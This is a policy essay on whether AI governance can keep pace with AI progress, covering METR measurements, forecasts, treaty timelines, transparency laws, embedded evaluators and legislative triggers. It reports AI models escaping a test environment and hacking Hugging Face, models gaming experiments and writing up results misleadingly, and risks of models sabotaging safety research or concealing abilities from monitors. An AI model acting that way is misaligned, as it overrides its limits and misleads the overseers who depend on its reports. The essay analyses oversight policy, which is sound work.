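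The 1925 process took place in time but still reached the wrong answer. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes show up soon and are easy to correct. For AI security, that would favor short contracts and rules that expire. His advice helps less with choices that can't be corrected, such as publishing a model's weights. A forum that met today might well lack the evidence it needed, as the committee did, because nobody knows whether mature AI will favor attackers or defenders. How long it could wait for better evidence depends on how fast AI is improving.

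### Measurements of AI's pace

Some of the newest evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's internal record of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, replotted it two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

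This doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the bend in the curve is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Anthropic's own curve, which Kaplan (2026) published on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also falls over time. Kaplan likewise notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

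Even if the bend is real, it may not last. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then got the gains from two years of ordinary research at once. The steep stretch would then be a period of catching up.

METR also studied Anthropic from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the speedup. The public learned of this about a year after the faster period began. It also couldn't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of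 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A less alarming explanation is that Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 could be a one-time gain from training models to reason at length. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced such models, and that AI agents were then too weak to have caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) partly fits this account. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A one-time doubling would still halve the time left before a given capability arrives, but progress wouldn't keep speeding up as it would under recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones with less and less human involvement.

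Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he thought recursive self-improvement had started. He said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He also argued that slowing down would give the public time to deliberate.

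METR's best-known measure is the length of tasks that AI can finish. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a horizon of eight hours does not mean that AI can do anyone's job. METR (2026) wrote in January that, on its original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. By November, METR's chart showed a doubling every 4 months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Over the 24-month process in the worked example, the horizon would grow about 11-fold at the older rate and 64-fold at the newer one. Witnesses in the early hearings would be describing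 systems that were long out of date when the decision took effect.

A trigger that depends on this measure could stop working just when it is needed, though. As of January, METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the human times for the rest, and in May it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

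### Forecasts, and reasons to doubt them

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its AI forecasts on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

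The group's methods give different dates for the arrival of the superhuman researcher. Its main model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate for Anthropic, gives a median of February 2027. Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, and extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated gives late 2027. The latest date, mid-2028, comes from extrapolating from what employees say about how much AI speeds up their work.

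These methods are not independent. The METR report was the biggest influence on the revision, so if nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic, several of the estimates are too early for the same reason. The group's forecasts have also moved a lot. Less than three months earlier, its most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. Forecasts that shift this much can't be used to set a deadline, but anyone designing a forum would be imprudent to assume that the next shift will be toward later dates.

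The best evidence for a slower pace comes from a direct test of whether AI can do the inventive part of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique, giving each 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. They compared the results with a recently published human technique that the models had never seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, and even that seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then wrote up the results misleadingly. Newer models that already knew the human technique did better but still couldn't match it.

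The result concerns one technique, and Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress exceptionally fast. It is also compatible with METR's estimate, because AI could double a company's speed by writing code and running experiments while people supply the ideas. It is harder to reconcile with AI becoming a superhuman researcher by February 2027, which would require it to overcome this weakness in about four months.

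Results from ordinary work support the same conclusion. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with results from internal work at OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A constant gap this size would delay a given milestone by only five or six doublings, or about two years at the current rate, but Naam's more important finding is that the gap is growing.

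### How long treaties and laws take

| Treaty | Formal negotiations began | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4 years 7 months |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month |
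| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | July 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 3 months |

These starting dates make the first three treaties look faster than they were. Ireland raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, diplomats in Geneva had been discussing chemical weapons since 1968, and chemists warned about the ozone layer in 1974. Counting from those years, the treaties took about 11, 29 and 14 years to enter into force. Even after that, China and France didn't join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, and the United States didn't finish destroying its declared chemical weapons until 2023.

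The notification treaty was so fast partly because the Chernobyl disaster had happened in April 1986 and partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had guidelines on the subject to draw on. Governments also only had to promise to tell one another about accidents, and the treaty needed just three ratifications to take effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65, and it required countries to give up weapons and admit inspectors. An AI treaty that decided who may hold the strongest systems would be closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

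The Montreal Protocol is the more encouraging precedent, because few companies made the chemicals and governments had already agreed on a framework convention in 1985. The protocol also makes later decisions binding sooner. The parties can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the result binds them all, including those who voted against, without a new round of ratification. Even so, an AI treaty that began formal talks in December 2026 and moved at the same speed would enter into force in January 2029, later than every date the AI Futures Project's methods give for a superhuman researcher. The treaty could still be in time if the skeptics are right.

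Legislatures can move much faster in an emergency than in calmer conditions. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress moved that quickly mostly by cutting deliberation, and in 2006 it made most of the act's expiring surveillance provisions permanent.

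### Different choices, different deadlines

AI security choices become hard to reverse at very different speeds, so comparing one forecast with one treaty gives the false impression of a single deadline. A decision in 2028 about Washington's framework for clearing new models might still be in time, since a later president could drop the framework. The companies' tiers of access will probably become hard to reverse sooner, especially if customers let their own security skills decline. Some restrictions may lapse on their own if open models catch up within the six to nine months that Lambert estimates.

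The 2027 forecasts matter most for the choice between centralized and pluralistic security, which could suddenly become hard to change if one developer automated AI research well before its rivals. A country that had not made this choice by then could still have years to decide how its hospitals buy their defenses, although it might have fewer suppliers.

A collective decision has almost no time once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the first downloads may come within minutes. Even a body that could meet the same day would be too late, so people who want a say in whether the weights are published have to agree on a rule before the developer is ready to publish.

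## Transparency requirements

People can't agree on a rule about a model until they know that it exists or is coming. The delay before they find out is the detection lag in the timing test, and transparency requirements shorten it by obliging companies to report on their models and the risks. Suppose a developer has trained a model that can break into most banks and is using it to build its successor. If the law requires a report only on release day, outsiders learn of the model after the developer has chosen its first customers. Requiring notice when the internal work starts could give them months to respond, but the notice helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

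### Three states and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with over 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents.

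According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company only has to explain whether and how it manages the risks. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation credits the law with holding developers to their own published commitments, but considers transparency insufficient by itself. The emergency office may pass incident reports on to the governor, the Legislature or the federal government, but it can't delay a release, and only the attorney general can seek penalties. The law's effect also depends heavily on how state agencies apply it. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues expect California's choices to influence AI governance well beyond the state.

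As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's text, but it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an office for frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has enacted SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, groups it with the other two as a law built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

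The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Unlike California, the EU requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so this notice can arrive before the model exists.

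The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Before signatories put a model on the market, they send the Commission a report on the model's risks. Since August 2026 the Commission can fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model, so it can do far more with a report than California's emergency office can.

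| Rule | Compute threshold | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty | Models used only inside the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation | Confidential risk summaries | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Much as in California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
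| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | 10²⁵ operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mostly exempt | Enforceable since August 2026 |

OpenAI wants Congress to build a national standard from the three state laws and then override them. It says these laws show that a consensus has emerged. Khan (2026) examines the proposal closely in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. She is less sure of that consensus, noting that the existing state, European and voluntary schemes don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. She also warns that Congress could cancel the state laws in one vote, while the federal testing methods that OpenAI's plan relies on may take years to develop. In the meantime, companies might have to report less than they do now.

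### Models that never leave the company

A developer may use a model internally for months before selling it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished version come too late, because a misaligned model could run unauthorized copies of itself inside the company or tamper with its successor's training. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator, but it has a good example. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test models.

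SB 53 partly covers internal use. An analysis for the California Legislature says that large developers must send the emergency office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Incident reports must state whether internal use was involved, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and the summaries are confidential, so citizens who want a say in whether a company should let its model train the next one can't read them.

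California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law defines a critical safety incident mostly by death, injury or catastrophe, and the hack caused none of these. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter SB 1047 that the governor vetoed, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but in August asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

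A better definition may be hard to write. Khan draws a comparison with a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, regulators still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

The EU AI Act's transparency duties apply to models that a developer puts on the market. A recital excludes models used for purely internal processes, as long as they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes most of its successor's code is arguably essential to a product, but a developer could argue otherwise until the Commission or a court decides.

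The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill in Congress, addresses the same gap. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced it the month after the hack. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, no federal agency had seen that incident coming. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's testing center for AI, would track how well AI systems do AI research on their own and test for this ability before a model's release. CAISI could also request developers' internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work no human had reviewed and how the company made those estimates.

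Anthropic published such figures in September, estimating that AI led 26 percent of its research and development and did none of it fully autonomously. Khan would object that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and that an obligation to monitor it can't bind anyone until there is one. That is a good reason not to attach penalties yet, but also a reason to collect the figures, since CAISI can hardly develop a measure without data. A more serious weakness is that the bill would only create a power to "request" the figures under testing agreements with the government, which companies enter voluntarily. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again.

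### The White House Accord

The White House responded to the summer's incidents with a voluntary pledge. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

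- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord covers internal use better than most of the laws do, because its first layer starts during training. But the reports go to the company's own directors, and the text doesn't require the company to publish anything or tell the government. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump described it as morally binding, and the signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

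Some of these layers already existed when the companies signed. Deutscher notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) that leading developers had internal controls, which sometimes failed. The model behind the Hugging Face hack had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

The board committee could make more difference. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. So the warnings had reached people with the power to act, and they didn't use them. Under the accord, such warnings should also reach directors who don't run the company. It is unclear whether those directors would slow down a profitable product. Amodei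 called the accord "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with roughly the same access as an AI company's employee. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR this access. It said it was not publishing everything because some safety information could help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see the evidence in private and publish their conclusions.

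The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, describes the access Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a third-party evaluator. They have company computers, desks and access to internal tools much like that of Anthropic's own risk team. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, model architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. The six are kept separate from the rest of METR so that they don't pass secrets to other companies.

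Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. It decides what evaluators in the lowest tier see and must approve what they publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. METR, in the third tier, has the same freedom to publish and much deeper access. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in categories fixed beforehand, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic decides what falls into them. METR may say publicly what access it had and whether it thought a deletion was justified.

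Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. SE Gyges (2026) made this objection a month before the new terms in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, too few staff, and too many friends at the companies it assesses. METR acknowledges the friendships and says it works in a research center that also hosts some AI company employees. The October terms removed Anthropic's veto over publication, but they name no outsider who could keep METR there if Anthropic ended the arrangement. Amodei (2026) proposes to change this by legally requiring embedded evaluators, one of five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

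Social ties don't seem to have made METR timid so far. On October 20 it reviewed one section of Anthropic's August risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It added that it would not trust the report's methods to detect a high risk if there were one. Anthropic had the right to block the review under older terms but didn't.

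Funding for evaluators is a further problem. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this kind of work, though it accepted free use of the models for its study of research speed. Anthropic pays its other large evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic's own definition of an independent evaluator requires that it not depend financially on the company it assesses, and it is hard to see how Accenture will meet that standard. Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or government money, but neither exists yet. It has promised a proposal on government support by December 15.

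### Whether companies keep their promises

The most systematic evidence on compliance concerns voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) used a detailed rubric to score the public disclosures of 16 companies that had made safety commitments to the Biden White House, all but one of them in 2023. The average score was just over half of the possible points, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but discloses nothing about it would also score zero, so the study measures disclosure better than it measures security. That distinction makes little practical difference to outsiders who must decide whether to trust these companies with dangerous models.

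California's law has had one prominent test. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the failure could violate the law, which makes a company's published commitments enforceable. Even if the accusation is right, the fine is at most $1 million per violation, whereas OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, as Basu noted later that month.

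Companies can also comply and still leave readers with the wrong impression. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described a large speedup in its research from AI, but less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate slightly under two times and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public description was defensible, especially since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but a legislator who read it would probably have pictured a smaller speedup.

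METR's October review found a similar gap on safety. After reading the private examples of worrying behavior, its reviewers judged that two ways a model could sabotage safety research were riskier than the public version suggested, and that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had removed.

Khan's analysis helps explain why audits may not catch this. Under OpenAI's proposed federal rules, the developer would write the framework, write the report and choose what to withhold. The yearly audit would check only whether the developer followed its own framework. Khan suggests a regulator should also receive a confidential, unredacted copy, and someone other than the developer should settle disputes over redactions.

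### What happens to the information

Reports often arrive long after the events they describe.

| Event | When outsiders could read about it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| METR finishes assessing internal models at four companies, March 16, 2026 | METR's report, May 19 | 9 weeks |
| Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, July 15 | METR's review, November 5 | 16 weeks |
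| Anthropic completes its February report on chemical and biological risks | Review by the biosecurity group SecureBio, July | About 5 months |
| A developer reports an incident to California, early 2026 | First summary for the Legislature, due January 1, 2027 | Up to a year |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR unusually good access, letting it examine their most capable internal models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes a more troubling case, because it involves a company's own early warning threshold. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then. If AI's time horizon has recently doubled every four months, as METR measured, it nearly doubled again before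 the public learned of this finding.

California's yearly summary is the slowest of the four. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on January 1, 2027, a year after the law took effect. The summary will combine incidents and remove names, so legislators may learn that something happened without learning which company was involved. The emergency office can forward an individual report sooner but is not required to.

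More staff could reduce some of these lags. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, including about fifteen interviews, and METR published it a week after the work ended. Anthropic's redactions were a larger loss than the delay. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, which is a broader right than the October terms describe. According to METR, Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. If so, publishing that information would shorten the time available for a decision, so transparency would conflict with having time to decide even if everyone acted in good faith.

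In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework it had set up under the June order. So even if companies report everything to the government, Congress, allied governments and the public may have to guess which models worry officials and why.

Information can also reach people who have no power to act on it. California's emergency office can't stop a release, METR can publish but not intervene, and readers of METR's reports can do even less. In the worked example about hospitals, the legislature was still six months late even with immediate detection, because the other lags remained.

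Khan gives the best reply to this criticism. Later oversight depends on published disclosures for its facts, and lawmakers can require them soon because companies, California and the EU already have templates. A trigger needs an agreed measurement, a pause needs some way to check who is complying, and citizens who deliberate about AI security need to know what the systems can do. Disclosure can provide the measurements, the means of checking and the knowledge of capabilities years before anyone agrees on how to use them.

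The reply is strongest for early disclosures. Most current rules require reports at release or after an incident, and the main exception is the European notice before a large training run. If an American law required a similar notice when a company first used a more capable model for AI research, with a copy to a committee of Congress, legislators would learn of the choice while the company was still making it.

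## Legislative triggers

A legislative trigger changes what happens when legislators do nothing, because it obliges someone to act or decide once a condition is met. Without one, a congressional committee could receive notice that a company was starting to use a more capable model for AI research and take no action. A trigger has five parts: a measured quantity, a threshold, a person or body that certifies the crossing, an automatic consequence, and a rule about who can waive it.

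Congress learned how much these parts matter when it tried to control the federal deficit. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set a lower deficit target for each year and required across-the-board spending cuts if the forecast deficit exceeded it. The act assigned the comptroller general to certify the figures, but in 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't give that job to an official it had the power to remove. Congress then gave the job to the president's budget office and moved the date for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. Officials met some of the targets by using optimistic forecasts and shifting payments between fiscal years. In 1990, facing very large automatic cuts, Congress replaced the system. A legislature can always waive its own trigger by passing another law, but it has to do so openly and find the votes.

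### Counting operations

Most AI laws with a numerical threshold measure the compute used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips, and an inspector can compare their figure with chip and electricity records. For a standard language model, the estimate is:

*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 10¹² parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 20 percent above the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53.

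The threshold is meant to identify dangerous models, but the number of operations needed for a dangerous ability keeps changing. The table uses invented figures to show some ways a capable model can fall below the threshold.

| Method | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Better algorithms reach the same ability with half the parameters and half the tokens | 5 × 10¹¹ | 10¹³ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
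| Sparse model that uses only a tenth of its 10¹² parameters for each token | 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Small model that learns from the standard model's answers | 10¹¹ | 10¹² | 6 × 10²³ |

A sparse model is usually weaker than a standard model with the same total number of parameters, but much stronger than its operation count suggests. A small model distilled from a larger one probably wouldn't match it at everything, but it might come close at one skill, such as finding software flaws, and one skill can be enough to make a model dangerous. Even if nobody tries to evade the rule, better algorithms make it less effective. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 4 × 10²⁵ in 2027 and about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in 2028, and would fall below even the European threshold of 10²⁵ in 2029.

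Later stages of training complicate the counting of compute, since they produced most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and creating artificial training data. It doesn't count the compute a model uses after release, although letting a model reason for longer can make it considerably more capable. Lowering the compute threshold would cover more of the dangerous models, but also harmless ones from university labs and small companies.

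A threshold in dollars has a different problem, because the amount of compute a dollar buys changes. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, covers systems whose compute would cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, the model in the example costs $120 million and the bill covers it. If prices halve, a developer could train the same model for $60 million, and the bill would not cover it. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the secretary of homeland security to update the definition every year.

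A Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, makes its 10²⁶ threshold much harder to change. The secretary of energy may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only after Congress enacts a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Correcting the threshold would therefore take about as long as passing a law. Requiring Congress's approval would keep an official from changing the threshold alone to target a disfavored company. The EU lets the Commission adjust its threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none.

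Compute seems most useful as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeded a compute threshold would have to submit it for testing, and the results would determine what happened next.

### What the American proposals would require

| Proposal | What it measures | Threshold | Who certifies | Consequence | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Training operations | 10²⁶ | Nobody named; developers must take part | Federal testing, and no outside release for those who refuse | Nobody |
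| AI Kill Switch Act | Harm or loss of control | For harm, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Secretary of homeland security | The secretary may order a shutdown | The secretary, by not issuing an order |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | A system's abilities | Superintelligence or any one "precursor" trait | A new Department of AI, and courts in prosecutions | Ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying it | Nobody for the ban; the department can end a separate pause |
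| Anthropic's leaked draft | Catastrophic risk from a model | The risk is imminent | A court | The government may block the model | The government, by not going to court |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers above the bill's threshold to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Those who refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day and could not release their models. But the bill sets no passing score, so a developer that cooperated could release a model however badly it performed. The developer could also use the model internally to build a successor, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company.

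Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the secretary of energy would recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days, with options that could include nationalization. Congress would not have to vote on any of them, so the trigger would guarantee information but not a decision. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill had two cosponsors in June 2026, and its committee had taken no action since receiving it.

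The AI Kill Switch Act comes from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from covered systems would have to be able to shut them down. The secretary could issue an order after any of four kinds of incident:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
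- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could still go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day. In June, when the Commerce Department closed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreigners, a law like this would have provided a stated legal test, a report to Congress and a clear route of appeal. It would still have left the judgment to a member of the cabinet, in an administration already fighting the company affected. MacAskill has proposed that a panel of experts certify when an international trigger has been met, which would be one way to separate that judgment from politics.

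A shutdown order also has practical limits. In *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, Yona doubts that anyone could shut down an uncontrollable system that had already escaped. A developer can't switch off copies of published weights either. And if a model conceals its capabilities well, the person who has to certify the concealment may never detect it.

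### Bans that start before anyone crosses a line

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to act before an incident. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is broader than the usual definition, since matching humans across most tasks is closer to AGI. Individuals who violated the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve companies that did.

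The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of AI had written safety rules. Companies would then submit plans before development and need approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) reports that the department's secretary would decide what counts as "advanced" and could adjust the definition as the technology changed.

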